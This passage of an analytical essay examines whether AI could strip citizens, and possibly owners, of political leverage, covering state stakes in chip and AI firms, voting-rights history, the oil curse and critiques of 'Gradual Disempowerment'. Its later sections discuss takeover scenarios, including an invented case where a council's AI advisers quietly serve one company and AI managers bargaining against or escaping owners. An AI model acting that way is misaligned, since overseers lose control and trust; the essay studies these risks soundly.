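China shows that a government can command valuable firms without nationalising them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company about to raise at least 34 billion dollars in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange halted the offering.

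Regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent of the lending on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. But the government also penalized other technology companies. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about 2.8 billion dollars, for abusing its market power. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York that June, and within days regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan.

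These firms employed many people and ran services that hundreds of millions used, so the government needed them. But their customers, staff and licences were in China, and the state could stop their owners from moving much money abroad. The firms resemble the citizen in Clark and colleagues' game whom the government needs but who can't credibly threaten to leave.

Their standing has since improved. As growth slowed in 2022, Chinese leaders promised to support internet companies. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators largely ended the campaign that July with another large fine. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI firm DeepSeek. A law to promote private business took effect that May.

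This partly fits Lindblom's argument, because a government that wanted investment had to treat investors better. The firms may also have influence that outsiders can't see. But Xi decided when to restore them to favour, and his government still gives them orders that cost them money. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, had made for the Chinese market.

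### Government stakes in chip and AI firms

In August 2025 the US government also agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already funded. President Trump had recently called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Trump said afterwards that the United States "fully owns and controls" the stake, according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*.

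The contract gives the government much less control than that suggests. Intel announced that the government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and must vote with the board on most matters. The deal also removed the original conditions on the grants, so the government gave up some control. It can buy another 5 per cent of the company cheaply, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. By contrast, a Chinese state-backed fund bought just 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in 2021 and got to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

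The stake could make the government depend on Intel. It was worth about 36 billion dollars by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). At that value, a regulation that lowered Intel's share price by 10 per cent would cost the government 3.6 billion dollars on paper. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* warns about this conflict between investing in one firm and regulating a whole industry. It also notes that Intel is the only company based in the United States that can make advanced chips, which would give the government a reason to protect Intel even without a stake.

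Washington has come closer to dictating terms to Nvidia and its rival AMD, although it owns no stake in either. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the government required both firms to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. It could charge for the licences because it could block the sales and the firms could not move beyond its reach.

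The government may take stakes in AI developers next. In June 2026, Trump said it might do so in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By early July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake*, 2026), and Sam Altman reportedly suggested that other leading AI companies do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

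A gift of shares might be a weak firm's concession to a strong state, as OpenAI was under growing scrutiny in Washington at the time, but it could also be a cheap way to buy protection. Five per cent of a company worth a trillion dollars is $50 billion, about 1 per cent of what the federal government collects in a year. That is too little to end the government's dependence on taxpayers, but enough to give officials an interest in the company's share price. If every leading firm gave the same percentage, none would fall behind its rivals.

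The military already works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to records that The Intercept sued to obtain (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). It could turn to another supplier when Anthropic refused its terms, but doing without all four would be harder.

Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is too dangerous for oligarchs to control. Nationalisation would take power from the owners, but whether the public gained any would depend on whether it could control the officials who replaced them.

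### What the state cannot take, copy or do without

AI owners can bargain with a government only if they have something that it cannot take, copy or do without. Suppose an AI firm's cooperation is worth 100 a year to the government. If the firm refuses, the government can seize its systems or turn to a substitute, and will choose whichever is worth more. The most the firm can demand, in money or in policy, is the difference between 100 and that better alternative. The numbers here are invented:

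| Situation | Value of seizing the systems | Value of a substitute | Most the firm can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only one firm is good enough, and its staff would leave after a seizure** | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| **A rival firm is nearly as good** | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| **The state can copy the latest model and run it well** | 85 | 40 | 15 |
| **The state has only an old copy, and the firm's new models are far better** | 35 | 40 | 60 |

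In 1951, Iran could seize the oil wells but couldn't sell the oil, so the seizure was worth very little. In 1975, Kuwait could take the wells and keep its customers. The Chinese state can often get most of the benefits of seizure by giving an order, because the owners and engineers can't easily refuse.

An AI firm may be able to recover leverage that an oil company would have lost for good, because AI models become obsolete and oil underground does not. How much it recovers depends on what the government wants AI for. A police force that already has a model good enough to track dissidents may be able to use it for years. An army that faces an enemy with better AI needs the newest model and the people who can build the next one.

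AI owners should therefore have the most leverage over governments that fear a technologically advanced rival, and the least over those that mainly want to control their own people. But a government that fears a rival also has the strongest motive to take over an AI firm. It would lose much of what it wanted if the researchers then quit or worked badly. As with the conscripts in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, it is easier to make researchers stay than to make them work hard, so they may have more leverage than the shareholders.

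## Whether voting rights outlast the bargains behind them

All the predictions so far assume that people lose political voice when governments stop needing what those people supply. But bargaining theories mainly explain why rulers granted rights, and rights may persist for other reasons. If so, citizens could keep a say in government even after they stop fighting the wars and paying most of the taxes.

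### Groups that kept the vote

Pensioners in rich democracies generally receive more from the government than they pay in tax. They can't strike and armies don't recruit them, but they still vote, and politicians compete for their votes. Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension every year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest, and they have broken the promise only once.

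Until 1918, a British man who accepted poor relief could lose his vote. Parliament abolished that rule and has never restored it, although far more people now depend on state benefits.

A bargaining theorist could reply that pensioners have other leverage. They own homes and savings, pay sales taxes, and have working children who would object if the government mistreated them. But their most obvious leverage is the vote, because politicians need votes to win elections. A right first granted in exchange for taxes or military service can therefore give politicians a new reason to listen to the people who hold it.

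Young men also kept the vote when armies stopped needing to conscript them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that men old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds still vote. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after it called up its last conscripts. A bargaining theorist can answer that a government may want to bring conscription back, and that young people still worked and paid taxes.

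The tax and war bargains only partly fit the history of women's suffrage. Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893 and in Finland in 1906, well before the First World War. French women worked in arms factories during that war but did not win the vote until 1944. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test, which excluded many of the young women who had made the shells. Employers dismissed large numbers of women after the war, yet Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. By then millions of women could already vote, and no party wanted to offend them.

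In all these cases, people lost one kind of leverage and kept others. AI could remove several at once if it replaced people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. These cases are good evidence that voting rights can survive the end of a particular bargain, but none involved a government that could do without most of its citizens.

### What keeps a right in place

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) offers a theory of how rights last. In its model, a ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. He falls if both resist, but each group loses something by resisting, and neither wants to resist alone.

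A constitution helps because it gives both groups the same idea of what the ruler must not do. If he cancels an election, everyone can see he has broken the rule, and each group can expect the other to resist. A government that took the vote from pensioners would likewise alarm many younger people, who might expect to be next.

This theory requires that citizens be able to bring down the ruler if enough of them resist, but not that they pay much tax. Voting rights might therefore survive a large fall in citizens' tax payments, as long as the government still needed people to enforce its orders. If AI systems could put down a united population, people could still use the constitution to decide when to resist, but resistance would no longer work.

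### Keeping the vote but losing the policy

Citizens can keep the vote but get less from it. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish "de jure" power, which people hold under the formal rules, from "de facto" power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. They argue that an elite that loses de jure power has a reason to gain more de facto power through bribery, control of political parties or violence.

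In an invented example, ten landowners want a law that keeps wages low, which would move 1,000 a year from 1,000 workers to the landowners. Each worker would lose 1 and each landowner would gain 100, so each worker has little reason to spend money fighting the law, while each landowner has a strong reason to spend money supporting it. Workers are still dangerous when they manage to organise, but nobody can predict when that will happen.

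Suppose ten landowners each spend 5 on political influence while workers have no vote. Workers then win the vote, which gives them an advantage worth 20. Each landowner now spends 7, and the extra 20 in total cancels out the workers' advantage, so the landowners are as likely to get their law as before. They raise their spending by exactly this much because they buy influence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to them. The value of the law and the price of influence have not changed, so they stop at the same lead over the workers as before.

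The offset is complete only under particular assumptions. The model has several possible outcomes:

| Conditions after citizens gain the vote | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **The elite's money buys as much influence as before** | Policy favours the elite as often as before, at a higher cost to the elite |
| **The elite's money buys less influence** | Citizens get their way more often, but not always |
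| **The vote gives citizens such a large advantage that the elite gives up** | Democracy can become permanent |
| **Abolishing elections is harder than changing policy** | Elections can survive for a long time while the elite usually gets the policies it wants |

Acemoglu and Robinson call the last outcome "captured democracy". In their version, the elite gets its preferred economic policies even more often than it would under a dictatorship, because it spends so heavily trying to escape democracy. That result depends on technical assumptions about how citizens' strength varies. Citizens may still prefer to keep elections, because democracy gives them public services that a dictatorship would not provide.

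The model also implies that a moderate increase in citizens' formal power can make the elite more likely to win, because the elite then has more to lose and fights harder. Reforms work better if they are large, or if they also limit what money can buy and reduce what the elite gains from control.

The main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but planters kept large estates and cheap labour through intimidation, lynching and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. Southern states later took the vote from most Black voters. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, although the constitutional amendment that protected their right to vote was still in force.

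Planters needed Black workers throughout this period, but this did not protect the workers' rights. As in Clark and colleagues' game, the workers had little leverage because they could not safely withhold their labour. Federal troops had helped to protect their vote until 1877, when the federal government stopped using them for this. The South's experience shows that a right is not safe just because a constitution contains it.

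In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite is more likely to control policy if it has few members and each gains a lot from control. AI could produce such an elite without any change to voting rights. But AI owners would also need to agree on what they wanted, and the backers of the rival AI campaign networks disagree with each other.

### Oil and elected governments

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when governments stop needing taxpayers. Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil makes countries less democratic, partly because oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil.

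Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. In 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found that as resource income rose, democracy tended to weaken in eight and strengthen in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found that across 163 countries between 1800 and 2006, higher oil income went with more democracy, if anything.

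*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Andersen and Ross pointed out that no country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, so most of the early years could not test the theory. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's comparison of the 53 countries had no control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as oil states.

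Their estimate of the size of the effect depends heavily on when they assume it began. If it began in 1980, about $2,600 more in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because each is an average across autocracies and democracies, and oil seems to matter mainly in autocracies.

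For AI, the effect in democracies matters more, because the worry is that people will lose rights they already have. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied autocracies and democracies in a single model, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They estimated how a country's resource dependence in one year affected its chance of being a democracy the next. Doubling that dependence cut the chance by 72 per cent in an autocracy as dependent as Saudi Arabia, and by 24 per cent in one as dependent as Egypt. In countries that were already democracies, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

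Wiens and colleagues explain this with the same bargaining theories that predict trouble from AI. A ruler with oil money doesn't need to offer citizens concessions in return for taxes, but citizens in Norway and Canada had won those concessions before the oil money arrived. They could then use elections and parliament to control how the government spent it.

This is the best statistical evidence that democratic rights can outlast the need for taxpayers, but every country in the study's most resource-dependent group was an autocracy. A democracy that got most of its revenue from AI would therefore be far outside the range of the democracies in the data. The study also counts a country as either a democracy or an autocracy, so it could not detect a captured democracy that still held elections.

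Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive but mixed evidence about democracies. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it harms poor democracies or those with weak institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also found signs of harm in developing countries when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* attributes recent democratic decline in Guyana, a new oil producer, to ethnic divisions and winner-take-all elections rather than oil.

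Ross's review includes seven studies of local government, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States, which found that oil money or similar windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. It also includes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which taxes led villagers to monitor officials more closely, but windfalls did not. So if a government relied on AI revenue, voters might pay less attention to how it spent the money, even if it kept holding elections.

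### Whose preferences US policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure how much influence American voters have between elections. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people supported a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

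The views of average citizens seemed to influence policy when Gilens and Page considered them alone, but that influence almost disappeared once they accounted for affluent people and interest groups. On a scale where zero means no influence, average citizens scored 0.03, interest groups 0.56 and affluent people 0.76. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the policy changes that four in five affluent people supported, and about 18 per cent of those that only one in five supported.

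Critics accepted that the rich had influence but doubted that middle-income people had none. The two groups usually want similar things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulated data that the method could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Peter Enns (2015) found that the two groups tended to favour the same proposals over others even when their levels of support differed, so a government that listened only to the rich would often please middle-income people too.

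*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examines the same 1,779 questions. Majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of them. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of these, and the middle class on 47 per cent. Simple counts like this can overstate the influence of whichever side opposes change, because most proposals fail anyway. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the popular summary of Gilens and Page's work, that the United States is an oligarchy.

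Later studies found a similar tilt in Europe. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2021) found that German policy followed the views of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones, and Schakel (2021) found the same in the Netherlands. Private campaign money matters much less in both countries than in the United States, so limits on campaign spending alone would probably not remove the tilt. Politicians in all three countries tend to be well educated and well off, which may partly explain the tilt.

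If average citizens often get what they want because affluent people want it too, they could lose influence because the two groups' interests diverge, without any change to elections. However, the "elite" in these studies consists mostly of well-paid workers. A household at the 90th percentile in the United States earned about $146,000 in 2012, usually from a job. AI could threaten the incomes of lawyers, managers and programmers while enriching a much smaller group of owners. Affluent workers might then side with the middle against the owners, and their influence would be a good test of bargaining theory. It should fade with their jobs if it came from their economic importance, but it could last much longer if it came from education, contacts and high turnout.

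### Permission to build

The law professor Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse*, an essay from August 2026, that ordinary people have only ever had power over those who needed something they could withhold, such as labour, taxes, sons or votes. "Where there is no need, there is no leverage," he writes, and rights that nobody has to respect turn into favours. He thinks AI can bring this about just by making elites depend less on ordinary people, even if it doesn't make them useless.

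Votes are an imperfect fit for Holmes's list because politicians need them under the law to win office. Better machines can end an employer's need for workers by changing how the business makes its products, but AI doesn't end a politician's need for votes unless someone also changes the law, ignores it or finds a way to control how people vote.

Holmes thinks citizens still have one kind of leverage over the AI industry, because data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed having a data centre built locally, with 48 per cent of all respondents strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Half of those opposed to data centres cited their use of resources, especially water and energy. Majorities in both parties were opposed,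 although strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56 per cent) than Republicans (39 per cent).

Other polls differ on the level of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) put it at 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March and 61 per cent in June and July. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap with Gallup. But opposition rose between Annenberg's two surveys, and another poll, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), found a level close to Gallup's.

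The residents' leverage comes mostly from a formal right. State law lets local governments decide what people may build, and residents elect those governments, so they can block a project even though they usually don't own the land or supply the electricity. Holmes's best example of remaining leverage therefore also shows that a right can give people leverage when they have little else to withhold.

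Holmes warns that a determined government could override local refusal. He names three powers it could use but gives no cases. Past uses of similar powers suggest that they work, though often less well than officials hope. The federal government can also avoid the question by building on its own land:

| Power | A case where officials used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Eminent domain, the forced purchase of property** | In 2005 the Supreme Court let New London, Connecticut, take people's homes for a private development | The developer never built there, and more than 40 states tightened their laws |
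| **Federal power to overrule states and localities** | In 2002 Congress overrode Nevada's veto of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain | Nevada's Harry Reid became Senate majority leader and helped to stop the project |
| **Emergency powers over the electricity grid** | In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open | The department renewed the order, but this power does not let it approve a data centre |
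| **Use of federal land** | In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres | Developers could avoid much local zoning but still needed power and water |

Nevada had a small share of the country's population and had lost the vote in Congress, but it still had two senators, and one of them gained enough power to reopen the question. Formal representation gave Nevada more influence than its residents could have gained by withholding anything from the nuclear industry.

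Local governments can also approve projects that residents oppose. In northern Virginia, where Holmes sets his essay, Prince William County's board approved a huge data-centre complex in December 2023 after a hearing of about 27 hours. The board's chair, who supported the project, had already lost a primary to an opponent of it. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county had not given the public proper notice. Neighbouring Loudoun County gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centres, so their owners have fiscal leverage over the county that they don't yet have over the federal government.

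One county's refusal has limited effect if the developer can go elsewhere. Suppose a firm needs ten sites and a hundred counties have suitable land. If 71 counties refuse, the firm can still choose among the other 29, although those counties can ask for more money or stricter conditions. Residents who refuse are in much the same position as a single AI firm that won't supply the army while its rivals will. They would have far more leverage if whole states refused together, but that would require state legislators to fear the voters more than they wanted the investment.

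## What gradual disempowerment adds to the bargaining theories

Bargaining theories can explain why citizens would lose leverage, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) concludes that AI owners and political leaders could lose control as well. That conclusion needs an extra premise about these owners and leaders, which the paper suggests in several places but leaves out of its six main claims.

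### What the argument about the state shows

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep large institutions working in their interests partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But they suspect that the institutions' need for human work and thought matters more, and that people overlook this need because institutions have always had it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws on Tilly, Levi and the rentier states to explain why states need their citizens, and it predicts that AI will weaken this need in three areas. A government funded by AI profits would have less reason to invest in people's skills. A government with automated police and troops would worry less about mutiny and unrest. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, people might be unable to use the legal system without AI help.

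Rulers could benefit if AI supplied their money and force. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that automating the security forces would give the government more power. They also say officials would want AI systems because, as long as someone controls them, these systems don't take bribes, build up their own following or defy orders out of conviction. A president who replaced unreliable generals with such systems would gain control. Kuwait's rulers likewise became stronger when oil freed them from depending on merchants. So Tilly, Levi and the rentier states help explain why citizens could lose political voice, but they give no reason to expect rulers to lose it too.

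### Passages that reach further

Kulveit and colleagues make the broader claim most clearly when they discuss the economy, where they argue that much power could pass to AI systems instead of to a small group of people. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide. People might stay rich through shares or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what to build and buy. Some AI systems might even "effectively own themselves."

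"Gradual Disempowerment" similarly suggests that politicians could come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Checking the advice might require more AI. Decisions could then become disconnected from "even politicians". In the most extreme version, the state works mainly to preserve itself and treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk.

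These possibilities have different winners and losers:

| What might happen | Who would lose | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments live on AI profits** | Taxpayers | AI owners or government leaders |
| **AI replaces soldiers and police** | Citizens, and troops who could have refused orders | Whoever commands the AI |
| **Politicians follow AI advice they cannot check** | Politicians | Whoever shapes the advice, if anyone can |
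| **Companies let AI make decisions to keep up with rivals** | Managers, and possibly owners | Owners who collect the profits, or the AI systems |
| **AI systems own themselves** | Human owners | The AI systems |

Owners clearly lose only in the last case. The passage about politicians is weaker evidence than it seems that all humans lose political voice, because a politician who depends on an AI adviser may really depend on the company that trained it.

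Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that institutions could keep each other in check. Governments can regulate companies, for example, and voters can replace governments. They reply that companies can also influence governments and voters. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow further. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes.

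Culture could make this worse. Until now, an ideology that did enough harm to its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could sustain and spread an ideology, it could harm people far more and still survive.

This explains why citizens might be unable to use one institution to recover what they lost in another. But the tobacco campaigns made tobacco companies richer, so the example gives no reason to think that the owners of a successful industry would lose control of it.

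### The missing premise

The whole argument, with the missing step added, goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them and partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in these roles will lose ground to those that use AI.
4. People have less influence over an institution that no longer needs them.
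5. When one institution stops serving people, it tends to weaken the others, and they often fail to correct it.
6. Owners and senior officials also lose effective control of the AI systems that work for them.

The first five premises are enough to conclude that most people would lose influence. The conclusion that all humans would lose influence also requires the sixth.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if institutions rely less on human labour and thought, humans will be less able to steer them. They mostly write about "humans" without separating workers from owners, so it is easy to miss that the argument fits the two groups differently. It makes sense for a worker whose influence comes from the threat to strike. But a shareholder who has never worked for a company keeps her votes when it replaces its staff, and she may gain influence because nobody is left to strike.

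She could still lose control in two ways. The company's AI systems might work too fast, or on too large a scale, for her to know whether they were following her instructions. Or they might follow every instruction, but she might stop giving any because each intervention lost the company business.

### Accounts in which some people stay in charge

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from much the same premises but mostly predict power concentration. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning organisations such as states and corporations, look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power through elections or revolt. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason and could weaken the second.

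Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They think that if governments came to depend on AI companies as these two depend on oil, it would show that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But Norway's citizens still control their government, so a high share of revenue from AI companies would be a warning sign at most.

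Drago and Laine also cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make such threats much weaker.

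Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then replace managers with AI, until only the top executives are left. They call this "pyramid replacement". At a small number of companies, they expect the board to replace the executives as well, though they call this their most speculative step. Even then, the board's human members made the decision, and the shareholders still own the company.

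They mainly expect power to concentrate among human elites, but they think humans in general could lose power later. They expect humans to control the powerful actors "at least for a while", and think much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers. In their worst case, humanity dies out because the economy slowly comes to favour AI power over human prosperity.

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is more clearly about human winners. It describes a future in which a few people make all the important decisions. They could get there by using AI to seize a government, by becoming rich enough to bypass it, or by making it hard for everyone else to see what was happening. The bargaining argument supports only the second route, because a group that stages a coup with obedient AI systems doesn't need to bargain.

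80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. The US government puts AI development under a nine-member council, and Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The council's AI systems have been quietly working for Apex. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the president drops the idea.

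The president in this story has as little say in the real decision as any politician in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but here Apex's executives get what they want. In either case, an outside observer could see an elected leader defer to an AI forecast, and would have to find out who could change the forecast to tell the cases apart. 80,000 Hours treats a takeover by AI systems themselves as a separate problem and ranks it even higher.

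### Restatement: citizens lose and owners gain

On the simplest interpretation, gradual disempowerment restates the worry about power concentration, in which nearly everyone loses political voice to AI owners or government leaders. "Humans in general" then means most humans, and the bargaining theories need no changes.

This fits everything that Kulveit and colleagues take from Tilly, Levi and the rentier states. *Position*, the paper in favour of taxing AI use, also presents their argument this way. It calls the problem the gradual disempowerment "of citizens" and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper mostly shows power concentration too, unless AI systems have goals their owners don't want.

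Even if Kulveit and colleagues' "Gradual Disempowerment" only restated the bargaining theories, it would add an explanation of why losses of several kinds of leverage might reinforce each other. The bargaining theories usually examine one resource at a time, such as taxes or soldiers. But if the paper is only a restatement, some people would still hold power.

### Extension: AI systems become the ones who bargain

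On a second interpretation, the bargaining theories still hold, but AI systems are among the parties that can bargain. If a government needed revenue or force that an AI system could withhold, it would have to take account of the system's goals. The system could have this influence without being conscious, as long as it consistently pursued some goal and cooperated less when a policy got in the way.

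A useful test is the legal proposal in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) for "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own but AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could act for the company and pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The main purpose is to let courts identify which AI caused a harm and make someone pay for it.

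The manager of an A-corp would have much the same bargaining position with the A-corp's owner as an AI firm has with a government. The manager could demand no more than the owner would lose by switching to the best replacement.

Arbel and colleagues mention a bargain of this kind. An owner might take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down, but if the A-corp was doing well, the owner might prefer to give its AI systems some of its assets as "salaries" to use for their own goals. The salaries would work like the rewards for Ticchi and Vindigni's conscripts, but unlike soldiers, AI systems can easily be copied, so competition between them could push their pay close to zero.

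A salary doesn't give the manager political voice, which requires influence over the government as well as the owner. Suppose the manager wanted cheaper electricity and could move the A-corp's business abroad until the government agreed. If the owner could order it to keep the business in the country, the government would only have to satisfy the owner. The manager would gain political voice only if the owner couldn't stop it, didn't notice or didn't think stopping it was worthwhile.

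The proposal makes this less likely in some respects. Every A-corp would have an identifiable human owner who could close it, and a public registry would make it easier for governments to tax or seize its property. An AI system that owned itself would have no human owner who could close it, but it might still have little leverage if the government could seize its computers. It might have much more if it could run copies of itself in other countries.

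But Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to end up pursuing the goals of their top AI managers. An A-corp that gave too much authority to AI systems with different goals would waste its money and might go under, so the survivors would be those whose managers kept control. That process doesn't guarantee that the managers' goals match the owners'. Arbel and colleagues also think that A-corps would benefit from trade and have a reason to defend the legal order against AI systems that broke the rules. A-corps could then be in a similar position to medieval merchants, who paid for legal protection and later gained seats in parliament.

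Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about gradual disempowerment. They say that if AI takes over much of the economy without A-corps, the profits may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. High taxes might discourage AI systems less than people, because AI systems may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors or allow only those with good records to grow large.

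This answer is reasonable as long as voters still control the government. Bargaining theorists would doubt that voters could keep that control if A-corps came to supply most of the government's revenue. Voters would then be asking the government to restrain the companies whose money it most needed. The answer therefore works best if governments make these rules before they depend on A-corps.

### Departure: competition without a bargain

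The third interpretation differs from the bargaining theories because it involves no demands or concessions. Instead, competition favours companies and states that give people less say in decisions, until the surviving institutions are no longer accountable to anyone.

Suppose companies in which people review every important AI decision do nine-tenths of an economy's business and grow by 5 per cent a year. The other companies have no human review and grow by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the companies without review have slightly more than half the business, even if no company has changed its policy. This happens sooner if companies also copy their faster-growing rivals.

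The owners of the faster companies become very rich. Each has the legal power to bring back human review but a strong reason not to, because her company would fall behind if the others didn't do the same. This can happen without the AI systems wanting anything or threatening anyone.

The example assumes that human review always slows growth, but unchecked AI might make expensive mistakes, and customers or governments might refuse to deal with companies that had no people in charge. A very rich owner could also accept slower growth to keep control. Competition would remove every human from control only if such owners lost their companies or those companies became too small to matter.

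Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who imagine automated companies that prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers. No part of the web has a commercial reason to protect people, and the web becomes harmful.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes something similar in government. Public outrage makes democratic debate look inefficient, so officials leave more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. They keep their votes, but power passes to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". Each step might not happen, since officials could respond to outrage by slowing down, and people could use AI to understand policy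 better. But if every step did happen, it would not be a bargain either, because the AI systems would have gained power without negotiating for it.

Competition between states is also part of bargaining theories, including Tilly's. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an older example from the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron later let rulers arm much larger forces, and power spread out again.

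In those examples, competition changed how many people rulers needed. A state that needed more soldiers had to offer more people something in return. The departure interpretation predicts a different result because the most competitive institutions would need hardly anyone, and even the people formally in charge would only slow them down.

### What each interpretation predicts

The three interpretations can look alike to an ordinary citizen, who loses political voice in all of them. They differ in what happens when someone at the top wants to change course:

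| | Restatement | Extension | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
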